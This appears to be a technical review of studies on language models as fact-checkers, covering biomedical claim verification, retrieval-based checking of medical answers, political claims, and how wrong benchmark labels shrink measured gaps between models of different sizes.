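The perfect scores also make the labels in MedFact-Bench look suspect. Jin and colleagues took each label from the original answer, turning "yes" into "support" and "no" into "contradict". But a question can have a well-established answer that a particular abstract doesn't settle. A careful checker would then answer "not enough information" and be marked wrong. On BioASQ-Fact that answer is always marked wrong, so a model that reads more carefully could score lower.

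Jin and colleagues suggest that about 0.73 may be a practical ceiling because the labels are noisy and ambiguous, and they list the conversion of questions into claims as another possible cause. When they reviewed their own trained models' errors, they attributed most of them to the data. Those models have only 3 billion parameters and also reach about 0.73, which would be surprising if the benchmark measured everything that GPT-5 does better. This is good evidence that the benchmark has a ceiling, but we can't infer from it how capable models would compare on harder, better-labeled claims.

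### Claims that are wrong in a less obvious place

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built such a test. They start from the observation that a claim usually asserts several things at once. A strict checker accepts it only if the evidence E supports every part c_i. A lazier one looks at the most prominent part, c*, and stops there:

$$\text{strict: accept if } E \models c_i \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{shortcut: accept if } E \models c^*$$

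Most existing tests use unsupported claims made by changing a prominent detail, such as a number or the direction of an effect. A model can reject these claims by checking only that detail or by checking the whole claim, so a high score doesn't show which it does. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote claims whose prominent part is right and whose error lies elsewhere. They call these *compositionally infeasible*, because finding the error should require combining several pieces of evidence.

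One example is a breast cancer trial that accepted only Japanese women with confirmed invasive cancer that was HER2-positive (a type with too much of a certain growth protein), a tumor larger than 2 cm and no earlier treatment. The altered claim correctly states the cancer type and tumor size, but adds that women may enroll regardless of their geographic or ethnic background. A checker that confirms only the medical criteria will accept this false claim.

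To produce these claims, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini listed five facts from the source, then wrote statements about how they relate and what follows from them. It changed one statement and wrote a claim that fitted the change. One researcher, whose background was in computer science rather than medicine, then discarded ambiguous or accidentally true claims, which left 203 of 242 for the trial reports. No second annotator checked the result.

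The trial reports come from NLI4CT, an existing dataset of expert-written claims about breast cancer trials. The next table shows results for eight closed models. The first three columns are percentages reported by Liu and colleagues. The last two are balanced accuracies calculated from those percentages, one for each kind of unsupported claim.

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Standard unsupported claims rejected | Compositional claims rejected | Balanced accuracy, standard | Balanced accuracy, compositional |
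|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 87 | 84 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 | 89 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 85.1 | 73.4 | 78 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 86 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2 | 91.6 | 82.3 | 88 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 84 | 81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 84 | 80 |

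Every model did worse on the compositional claims. On average, the eight models rejected 90% of the standard unsupported claims and 81% of the compositional ones. Length doesn't explain the drop, although the compositional claims tend to be longer. When the researchers rewrote 50 standard claims from each dataset in a longer and more formal style, accuracy barely changed. GPT-5-mini also didn't seem to benefit from having written the claims, since it scored the same on a sample of the trial claims after a Google model had reworded them.

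The models rejected between 73% and 89% of the compositional claims, but most of that spread comes from how readily each model rejects any claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 86% of the compositional claims but wrongly rejected nearly a quarter of the supported ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash caught only 74% but was much better at accepting supported claims. Seven of the eight models have a balanced accuracy between 80 and 84 on the compositional claims, a range no wider than their 84 to 89 on the standard ones. Each balanced accuracy has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the ranking within either range means little.

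Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the prompt. When they told Gemini 3.0 Flash to reject a claim if any part lacked support, it caught more compositional claims but also wrongly rejected more supported ones. The change moved its results along a curve that also passed through Claude Sonnet 4.5's result. The two models seem to distinguish supported from unsupported claims about equally well but require different amounts of support before accepting one.

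The researchers also tested whether models overlook the relevant facts or fail to put them together. Giving models a list of the facts did not consistently help, but adding statements about how the facts relate did. They conclude that models mainly struggle to combine evidence. Their example doesn't fit that conclusion well, because one line about Japanese women is enough to refute the claim. In some failures, the model may simply not have checked a minor part of the claim.

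### What the Qwen3 models add

Liu and colleagues ran the same test on open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also built compositional claims about scientific tables from the SciTab dataset and charts from SciVer. Both sets draw on computer-science papers, so only the trial reports are biomedical. In the results table, a "drop" is the difference, in percentage points, between the rejection rate for standard unsupported claims and the rate for compositional claims.

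| Evidence | Closed models, average rejection rates | Closed models, range of drops | Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports (NLI4CT) | 90% standard, 81% compositional | 5 to 14 | 93.6% and 73.4% at 32B, a drop of 20 |
| Tables (SciTab) | 90% standard, 82% compositional | 2 to 15 | Drop shrinks from 59.5 at 0.6B to 8 at 32B |
| Charts (SciVer) | 86% standard, 73% compositional | 5 to 27 | Limited gains from size |

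The results on trial reports show most clearly that ordinary benchmarks can hide large differences between models. On standard unsupported claims, Qwen3 32B scored 93.6%, close to the 94.1% scored by GPT-5.4, the best of the closed models. On compositional claims, Qwen3 32B fell to 73.4%, level with GPT-4o-mini and 15 points behind GPT-5.4. A lenient threshold can't easily explain this drop, because a lenient model would also have accepted more of the standard unsupported claims.

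Model size has its strongest effect on the tables. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rejected 86.5% of the standard unsupported claims but only 27% of the compositional ones. This gap shrank by about nine points per doubling of model size over the 5.7 doublings from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. A model as small as 0.6 billion parameters probably did not work through the tables properly, and it may have picked up on a cue in the wording of the standard claims.

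The results in the table come from runs at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most likely next word. At temperature 1, which allows more randomness, the smallest model showed no drop in accuracy on compositional claims. In the study's main runs, at temperature 0.6, accuracy on these claims still improved steadily with size. How steeply accuracy rises with size therefore depends on the temperature, but compositional claims were harder in every case except the smallest model at temperature 1.

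Larger models did little better than smaller ones on charts. This task required reading images as well as text, so Liu and colleagues used the vision versions of Qwen3. The closed models also did poorly, and Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected only 61% of the compositional claims. Errors in reading the charts could hide any benefit of size for reasoning about them.

### Whether size helps less or stops helping sooner

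The compositional results suggest that models still have room to improve at checking biomedical claims. Even GPT-5.4 missed 11% of the altered trial claims and rejected 20% of the supported ones, although faulty labels could account for some of those errors. The plateau partly holds on this harder test. Most of the closed models still score close together, but the 32-billion-parameter open model falls behind on the claims that ordinary benchmarks leave out.

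Increasing model size seems to help about as much on biomedical claims as on summaries at first, but it seems to stop helping sooner. On the summary sets, Llama gained another seven points between 70 and 405 billion parameters. On MedFact-Bench, no model beat Llama 70B by more than two points, and on SciFact within ClearFacts, the 405-billion-parameter model gained nothing.

Extra model size probably adds little here partly because the evidence is short. The titles and abstracts in Jin and colleagues' training data average 271 words, and many of the benchmark's claims restate a paper's main question. The claims are therefore more like those in Reveal, where extra size also added little, than like summaries of long articles. Noisy labels then hide part of any advantage the larger models still have.

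For routine claims about a single abstract, an open model of about 70 billion parameters is a reasonable substitute for the closed models in these tests. The substitution is riskier for claims that combine several conditions, such as who may enter a trial or which patients a result applies to. Liu and colleagues tested no open model above 32 billion parameters, so it is not known whether one of 70 billion would match the closed models on these claims.

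## Medical claims when the checker must find the evidence or rely on memory

The biomedical tests above gave each checker the right abstract. A hospital checking a chatbot's advice has only the advice itself, so its checker must search for evidence or work from memory. Accuracy then falls sharply, even for the strongest models. In a test on chatbot answers to medical questions, GPT-5.4 caught about a quarter of the errors that clinicians had confirmed. Larger models still tend to do better, but search quality matters more than size. Poor search results also remove part of the advantage that large models get from memory.

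### How retrieve-then-verify works

The usual method, *retrieve-then-verify*, has four steps. A language model first splits the answer into short claims, keeping any condition that limits them, such as "during pregnancy". A search system then uses each claim as a query and returns the closest passages. The fact checker reads those passages and labels the claim. Finally, a program combines the labels into a verdict on each sentence or a score for the whole answer.

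Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, examined each step on medical answers. Their splitting tool, MedScore, turned 540 answers into 27,751 claims, about 51 per answer. The search covered 30.3 million passages from PubMed, medical textbooks and the clinical reference work StatPearls, and returned ten passages per claim. The checker chose between "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" and "ambiguous", the last for passages that conflict. In the main analysis, a sentence s counted as wrong if the checker refuted at least one of its claims c:

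$$\text{flag}(s) = 1 \quad \text{if } \text{verdict}(c) = \text{refuted for some } c \in s$$

With this rule, false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly refutes a true claim with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, it flags a true sentence of k claims with probability

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

For three claims and a 5% error rate, that is 14%. The sentences in this study contained 2.7 claims on average.

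### Errors that clinicians found

The answers come from MedExpert, a dataset in which clinicians flagged 225 sentences about mental health and prenatal care as false. Five clinicians reviewed these sentences for Huang and colleagues and confirmed only 86 as errors. They reclassified the other 139 as correct, including 37 that left something out but stated nothing false. Experts evidently disagree a lot about what counts as an error. The reviewers also saw the six tested models' verdicts and reasoning, so the final labels are not fully independent of the models.

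The false alarms and balanced accuracies below are calculated from the study's reported precision and recall. The last column is the share of verdicts whose written reasoning was correct at every step.

| Checker | Parameters | Errors caught, of 86 | Correct sentences flagged, of 139 | Balanced accuracy | Reasoning fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | 24B | 30 (34.9%) | 25 (18%) | 58% | 64% |
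| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 22 (25.6%) | 17 (12%) | 57% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 19 (22.1%) | 11 (8%) | 57% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B | 17 (19.8%) | 12 (9%) | 56% | 75% |
| MedGemma 27B | 27B | 14 (16.3%) | 11 (8%) | 54% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 7 (8.1%) | 6 (4%) | 52% | 67% |

Mistral Small 3, the smallest model, caught the most errors. Mistral Small 4 is 14 months newer and has five times as many parameters, but it caught only slightly more than half as many. The sample is small, though, and Mistral Small 3's lead of eight sentences over GPT-5.4 isn't statistically significant. The only clear differences in recall are that Mistral Small 3 beat both Gemma models and that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 beat Gemma 3.

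Mistral Small 3 also flagged correct sentences more often. When false alarms are included in the scoring, all six models score between 52% and 58%, little better than guessing. The 139 correct sentences were unusually hard because a clinician had once objected to each. On the full dataset of about 10,000 sentences, Mistral Small 3 flagged roughly 11% of the sentences that the original clinicians had accepted, and GPT-5.4 flagged roughly 6%. Because those clinicians had flagged only 2% of all sentences, about one in 20 flags from either model matched one of theirs.

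The choice of which verdicts count as flagging an error matters more than the choice between these two models. When the researchers also counted "no evidence" and "ambiguous", GPT-5.4's recall on the 86 errors rose from 25.6% to 55.8%. But it then also flagged 39% of the correct sentences, so its balanced accuracy hardly changed.

### Sound reasoning and missed errors

The models rank very differently on reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 graded 281 explanations from each model on six points, including whether the model used the relevant passages, understood them and drew a conclusion they supported. GPT-5.4 got everything right in 89% of its explanations and Mistral Small 3 in 64%. Mistral Small 3 overlooked relevant passages in 21% and misread passages in 16%. Huang and colleagues conclude that Mistral Small 3's high recall is mostly luck.

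The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. The researchers compared one system's reasons with the clinicians' reasons. Of the 48 errors it caught under the broader definition of an alarm, it flagged 38 for the clinician's reason. The total of 48 matches GPT-5.4's, and the paper reports no such comparison for Mistral Small 3. Claude's grades also agreed only moderately with human graders' (kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lowest, at 0.26, on whether a model had used the right passages, one of Mistral Small 3's two weakest points.

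An overseer should give more weight to the errors a model catches than to its reasoning score, provided false alarms are counted too. A checker can correctly report that ten irrelevant passages settle nothing and still let a dangerous sentence through. Most of the claims were also easy to approve. GPT-5.4 labeled 78% of them as supported, so a high reasoning score is little evidence of how well a model handles the rare claims that are wrong. Reasoning scores are still useful for identifying models that object for the wrong reason. Such a model may send a human reviewer to the wrong part of the sentence, and its success on one dataset may not carry over to another. The six models are too close to rank on errors caught and false alarms together.

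### Better search, more reasoning and medical training

Huang and colleagues then changed one part of the process at a time, keeping GPT-5.4 as the checker. Four search systems gave recall between 18.6% and 25.6%, with no significant difference between them. The best, a general-purpose model called Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned much better passages than the medical search model MedCPT, but only 14.5% of its passages met all five of the researchers' standards, compared with 2% for MedCPT. The standards included matching the claim's topic and patient group and taking a position on the claim.

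Checking some medical claims takes more than finding a passage on the same subject. In the researchers' example, a checker may have to compare a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours with a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The checker then has to assume a weight and calculate the dose.

Searching the web instead of the medical collection lowered recall to between 15% and 17%. For example, one sentence equated dizziness on standing with orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure on standing. A clinician objected that orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis, not just dizziness. GPT-5.4 also rejected the sentence when given passages from the medical collection, but accepted it when the web search found a university hospital page that used the two terms interchangeably. Hospital websites simplify for patients, and a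 checker that relies on them will approve the same simplification in a chatbot's answer.

More reasoning did not help either. GPT-5.4 used eight times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting as at its low setting, but its recall was 25.6% at both. Medical training may have helped a little. MedGemma, which shares its design and initial training with Gemma 3, caught 14 errors, while Gemma 3 caught seven. That difference is too small to be certain, and MedGemma still did worse than GPT-5.4.

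The largest differences came from the claims themselves. The researchers removed the evidence supplied with four existing datasets, then ran GPT-5.4 with the same search on the claims. They also measured how many of each dataset's source documents were in the medical collection.

| Dataset | Source documents in the collection | False claims caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90% | 81% | 57% |
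| SciFact-Open | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| HealthVer | 42% | 38% | 40% |
| CovidFact | 14% | 34% | 95% |

The same model with the same instructions caught 81% of false claims in SciFact and 34% in CovidFact, a larger gap than between any two models in the study. The collection contains most of the research abstracts that SciFact's claims come from, but lacks most of the news and other web pages that many of CovidFact's claims come from. Recall closely follows the availability of evidence, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

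### Model size with and without search results

The six checkers in the MedExpert test come from different makers and generations, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested several sizes of the same model on 1,752 health claims from five datasets. Each model labeled a claim as supported, contradicted or unaddressed and wrote out the relevant evidence. It did this both from memory and with abstracts from a PubMed search, and every model got the same abstracts for a given claim.

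The next table gives macro F1 for the dense Qwen3.5 models. Random guessing would score about 32. Each average covers four prompts, two of which included worked examples. Those examples differed between the two conditions, so the zero-shot columns are the fairer comparison.

| Qwen3.5 model | Memory, zero-shot | PubMed search, zero-shot | Memory, average of four prompts | PubMed search, average of four prompts |
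|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.8 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| 4B | 41.8 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |
| 9B | 43.1 | 43.1 | 39.9 | 41.5 |
| 27B | 45.0 | 39.3 | 43.6 | 40.5 |
| *Gain per doubling, 2B to 27B* | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Search results roughly halved the benefit of using a larger model. The 2-billion-parameter model had so little medical knowledge that the abstracts could hardly lower its score, while the 27-billion-parameter model lost nearly six points in the zero-shot comparison. The dense Gemma 4 models showed the same pattern more weakly. Between the 2-billion-parameter and 31-billion-parameter models, the average score across four prompts rose by about seven points from memory and by between five and six points with search.

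The abstracts did harm because they often had little to do with the claim. When the researchers knew which article a claim came from, the search put that article in the top ten results only 22% of the time. More than half of the test claims came from PUBHEALTH, a collection of claims from health news and fact-checking sites, and PubMed is a poor place to check those. One claim blamed a train crash involving members of Congress on a "Deep State" plot. A Qwen model correctly rejected it from memory, then called it unaddressed after reading PubMed abstracts. The abstracts did help with a claim that low blood chloride predicts death from heart disease, where the model correctly changed its answer from unaddressed to supported.

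The right evidence helped far more than size did. Deka and Singh also asked three models for the label alone. The models averaged 33.1 from memory, 34.3 with search results and 64.8 with the datasets' own evidence. The last score may be inflated where that evidence was a fact-checker's explanation, which may give away the verdict. Still, the gain of more than 30 points is over twice the 13 points that Qwen3.5 gained when its size increased more than thirteenfold.

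However, the scores from memory are a poor measure of medical knowledge. The reference label for 23% of the claims was "unaddressed", which depends on a document the model never saw. BioBERT, a small biomedical classifier that the researchers trained on the same datasets, scored 56.0 from the claim alone, higher than any of the language models. It probably learned to predict labels from the wording of a claim or the dataset the claim seemed to come from.

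In this study, a model's total parameter count is a better guide to its score from memory than its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Smith and colleagues found the same for recall of scholarly references. Qwen3.5 35B uses only 3 billion parameters per token, but from memory it averaged 41.1, better than the dense 9-billion-parameter model. Gemma 4 26B uses 4 billion and averaged 40.3, compared with 37.6 for the dense 12-billion-parameter Gemma. In their own analysis of size, Deka and Singh list these models by active parameters, which makes them look unusually good for their size.

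### The same comparison on political claims

Web search worked better for political claims. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues) tested Llama models on 17,856 statements by public figures that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and January 2024. Each prompt included the speaker, the setting and one worked example per label, with or without short extracts from ten web results, which excluded fact-checking sites. The scores are macro F1 for three labels: mostly true, half true and mostly false.

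| Model | No evidence | Web results | Gain from web results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.2 | 39.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 44.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.9 | 52.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 2.6 |

The two Llama 3.1 models give the cleanest comparison of size. Each doubling in size between them added 3.5 points without evidence and 2.3 points with it, so search again reduced the benefit of size. On these claims, search improved both models, but the larger one only slightly.

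Sahitaj and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that larger models benefit more from evidence. In three-label classification, the smaller models gained more in macro F1, and in five-label classification the gains showed no consistent advantage for the larger ones. The researchers' test found no significant difference between model sizes in how much evidence improved classification.

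The large models' advantage without evidence may also come partly from having memorized PolitiFact's verdicts. All four models had training data up to December 2023, which covers nearly all of the claims, and larger models memorize more of their training data. Excluding fact-checking sites from the search doesn't remove verdicts that a model has already memorized. Size could therefore help less on new political claims.

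The best score, 55.0, is low for a large model with web access. This is partly due to the middle label, because reasonable people disagree about when a statement is half true. With only two labels, the same model's accuracy was 73.4%.

### Checking Chinese medical texts from memory

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner test of memory because models are unlikely to have seen its 2,116 Chinese medical texts, which a commercial partner had never published. (It is unrelated to MedFact-Bench, the English benchmark by Jin and colleagues.) Half of the texts are correct, and half contain a single error. One, for example, includes intermittent cardiac arrest in a plausible list of symptoms of varicose veins. The models received no evidence and had to say whether each text contained an error and, if so, where.

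The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published precision and recall for prompts that neither included worked examples nor asked for step-by-step reasoning. The last column is the share of faulty texts in which the checker found the actual error.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals, average of three | 77.0 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 76 | 66 |
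| *Closed models* | | | | | |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 67.1 | 76.3 | 71.4 | 69 | 69 |
| XiaoYi | 66.9 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 69 | 70 |
| o1 | 71.6 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 69 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 58.4 | 79.7 | 67.4 | 61 | 56 |
| o3 | 56.0 | 89.6 | 68.9 | 60 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7 | 97.1 | 66.6 | 51 | 83 |
| *Open models* | | | | | |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.2 | 71.8 | 69.4 | 68 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.6 | 37.9 | 52.0 | 65 | 32 |
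| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 91.0 | 68.5 | 58 | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 54.5 | 89.5 | 67.7 | 57 | 74 |
| II-Medical 8B | 56.9 | 72.2 | 63.6 | 59 | 26 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 60.0 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 59 | 17 |

F1 is misleading on this benchmark. A checker that flags every text would score 66.7, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which flagged nearly all of them. Qwen2.5 72B scored only 52.0 because it flagged too few texts, but it distinguished correct from faulty texts much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. He and colleagues call the tendency to find errors in correct text "over-criticism", and found that it grew worse when several copies of a model debated each answer. For DeepSeek-R1, debate raised recall from 91% to 96% but lowered precision from 55% to 53%.

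The best open model matched the best closed ones in balanced accuracy, within each figure's margin of about two points. All of them trailed the medical professionals by about seven points. Two features of the benchmark complicate the comparison. First, the researchers had removed texts that all of seven chosen models judged correctly. Six of those seven were closed, including o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the selection probably hurt closed models more. Second, XiaoYi comes from iFlytek, whose medical division built the benchmark.

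Model size matters much more for locating an error than for detecting that a text contains one. II-Medical 8B flagged 72% of the faulty texts, as many as Qwen3 235B, but it located the error in only 26%, compared with 58% for the larger model. In nearly two-thirds of the faulty texts it flagged, it therefore objected to the wrong thing. Both of the small models had medical training, which did not make up for their size. In the one comparison within a model family, Qwen2.5 models reasoned step by step, and increasing the size from 32 to 72 billion parameters raised F1 from 44 to 52 for locating errors and from 60 to 64 for the verdict. A study that scores only verdicts can therefore make small checkers look more useful to a human reviewer than they are.

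Adding evidence improved both models for which the researchers report such a test, but the size of the gain depended on the source. DeepSeek-R1's F1 for locating errors rose from 61 to 68 with verified texts from the same partner, and to 62 with medical journals and clinical guidelines. The partner's texts came from the same pool as the test items, so some probably contained nearly the same passage without the error. The smaller gain is closer to what a real search would achieve. With the journals and guidelines, DeepSeek-R1 located 71% of the errors, compared with 76% from memory.

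### Accepting false medical advice

The broadest evidence that larger models resist medical falsehoods better comes from *Mapping the Susceptibility of Large Language Models to Medical Misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*), which tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. The prompts used health rumors from public forums, invented cases that physicians had checked, and real hospital discharge notes into which two physicians had inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus.

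With a neutral prompt, the models accepted nearly a third of the false claims overall and close to half of those in discharge notes. They accepted a much smaller share of those in forum posts, so a formal clinical style seems to make models more likely to accept false advice. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. The trend had exceptions, including a mid-sized model that accepted the fewest false claims of any that gave usable answers. The models came from different makers, so differences in safety training could also explain part of the gap.

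The acceptance rate counts only the false claims that a model accepts, so it does not measure how often the model rejects true advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro would score very well on this measure for the Chinese texts, where it missed only 3% of the errors, but it also flagged about 94% of the correct texts. Larger models may be better at recognizing false medical advice, more likely to object to any advice, or both, and the acceptance rate alone cannot show which.

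## How wrong labels change the measured effect of size

All the scores so far measure how often a checker agrees with reference labels, and some of those labels are wrong. Random mistakes in the labels make the gap between a weak checker and a strong one look smaller than it is. When Seo and colleagues corrected labels and removed ambiguous claims to build ClearFacts, the lead of OpenAI's o1 over Llama 8B grew from 13.7 points to 18.2. But they used other language models to find the suspicious labels, and this may have favored similar models.

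### What random errors do to a gap

Suppose a checker judges a share a of claims correctly, and a share e of the reference labels are wrong. With two labels, the checker's verdict matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong. If the label errors have nothing to do with the checker's errors, its measured accuracy m is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

and the measured gap between two checkers is

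$$m_1 - m_2 = (1-2e)(a_1 - a_2)$$

Wrong labels shrink every accuracy gap between checkers by the same factor. In the claims that Seo and colleagues started from, 6.7% of the labels proved wrong, which gives a factor of 0.866. A checker that is right 70% of the time scores 67.3%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84.6%, so the measured gap is 17.3 points instead of 20. A perfect checker scores 93.3%.

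Wrong labels also account for a larger share of a more accurate checker's apparent errors. In this example, they cause 39% of the apparent errors for the checker that is 90% accurate and 14% for the one that is 70% accurate.

Random label errors shrink the measured gaps between checkers but don't change which one ranks first, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the ranking is guaranteed to hold in general only if every item is equally likely to be mislabeled and every wrong label is equally likely. If label errors cluster on hard claims or mostly go in one direction, the worse checker can score higher.

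Label error rates can be much higher than 6.7%. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that after two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and labels on which two annotators agreed were 89% accurate. If yes/no labels had random errors at these rates, every measured gap between models would be 54% of its true size with labels from one annotator and 78% with labels on which two agreed.

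### Correcting the labels in ClearFacts

Seo and colleagues started with 1,749 claims. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 405B) judged every claim and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the original label on 40% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini then graded the explanations, using three separate prompts to check whether an explanation covered every part of the claim, whether it led logically to the verdict, and whether each step was sound. People inspected only the 344 claims for which the explanation passed all three tests, and the rest kept their original labels.

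Five of the paper's authors inspected the claims, with two people on each. They read the document, the claim and the model's reasoning, then judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether any of it was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and not debatable, they counted the original label as wrong. If both found it incorrect and not debatable, they counted the model as wrong. They classed the remaining claims as ambiguous. The two annotators agreed on only 52% of the claims at first, so the team reviewed the disagreements.

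Of the 344 claims, 117 were mislabeled, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were model errors. The researchers corrected the 117 labels and moved the ambiguous claims to a separate set called GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 claims form ClearFacts.

The scores below are macro F1, measured with no worked examples in the prompt. The R1 models are open models trained further on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

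| Checker | Original 1,749 claims | ClearFacts | Change | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | +8.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | +11.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | +12.3 | 7.5 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | +12.0 | 11.1 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | +12.1 | 8.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | +12.7 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | +10.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | +7.8 | 30.9 |

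Comparing the two Llama models shows most directly how the measured effect of size changes. The larger model's lead grew from 7.9 to 10.9 points, so each doubling in size appears to add 3.5 points instead of 2.5.

The small trained checker MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. The new order from third to sixth place means little, because those scores are less than two points apart, about the margin of error for a single score. But MiniCheck also went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind, a change larger than that margin.

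The formula predicts the change in o1's lead over Llama 8B well. Suppose that the ambiguous claims had arbitrary labels, which would give neither model an advantage. Among the other 1,590 claims, 7.4% had wrong labels. Treating macro F1 as accuracy, the true gap of 18.2 points should then have looked like

$$18.2 \times \frac{1590}{1749} \times (1 - 2 \times 0.074) \approx 14.1$$

which is close to the 13.7 points in the original data.

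### Ambiguous claims

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims by the main source of doubt.

| Source of doubt | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | The document mentions a photographer called Richardson, and the claim names Terry Richardson |
| Wording | 30% | A betting company says its tweet was a joke and meant no offense, and the claim says it apologized |
| Outside knowledge | 20% | The document lists a consonant by its phonetic symbol, and the claim calls it the Spanish ñ |
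| Numbers | 10% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198" |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Reasonable readers could disagree about whether the betting company apologized. Rounding 197.9 to "around 198" seems harder to dispute, so some of these claims may have had wrong labels.

On GrayFacts, Llama 8B scored higher than o1, but both scored far below chance. The way claims were selected explains the low scores better than the suggestion by Seo and colleagues that the source datasets follow different conventions for labeling ambiguous claims. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of the four models had disagreed with its label, so other models that read the claim the same way were bound to score badly. Inconsistent conventions alone should produce scores near chance.

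The ranking on GrayFacts mostly reflects how strict each checker is. o1 called about 86% of the claims supported and was nearly always marked wrong, so most of the original labels must have been "unsupported". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MiniCheck called only 56% supported and had the two highest scores. Llama 8B's small lead over o1 is therefore not evidence that small models handle ambiguity better.

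### Whether the corrections favor certain models

Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of their ranking because the corrections might favor them. This is only a partial safeguard, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. o1 is from the same company as two of the flagging models, and the ranked Llama models are from the same family as a third.

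A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that the corrections favored general-purpose language models. If the label errors had been random, each checker would have agreed with the 117 corrected labels about as often as it was right on ClearFacts overall. If we again treat macro F1 as accuracy, o1 agreed with about 93% of the corrected labels but was right on 85% of all claims. Llama 8B agreed with about 75% and was right on about 67% overall. MiniCheck agreed with about 74% and was right on about 81% overall, so the corrections probably explain part of its fall in the ranking. Each estimate could be off by several points. But o1 and Llama 8B seem to have benefited about equally, so the bias probably did little to widen the gap between them.

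The procedure had other weaknesses. The annotators read a model's argument against the label before they decided, and they saw only arguments that another model had approved. Their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but warned them not to trust it fully. Nobody checked the claims on which all four models agreed with the original label, so any wrong labels among them remain in ClearFacts.

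Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided the first of these problems. They ran four models on 640 examples from four datasets to flag those where the models' answers differed from the labels. Two of the researchers then relabeled the flagged examples without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They found that 6% to 21% of the examples in each dataset were labeled wrong, including 17% in the summarization dataset.

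With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and Llama 3 8B's from 52% to 55%, so the gap between them grew from 21 points to 28. The formula predicts almost exactly this change, since an average error rate of 13% should make a true gap of 28 points look like 21. Both models had helped to flag the labels, but the accuracy of GPT-4o, which had not, also rose, by nine points.

After the test labels were corrected, one small classifier, DeBERTa-v3, lost three points and fell from second to eighth of nine. Nahum and colleagues had trained it on uncorrected examples from the same four datasets, so it had probably learned some of the labelers' mistakes, which gave it an unfair advantage on the original test labels.

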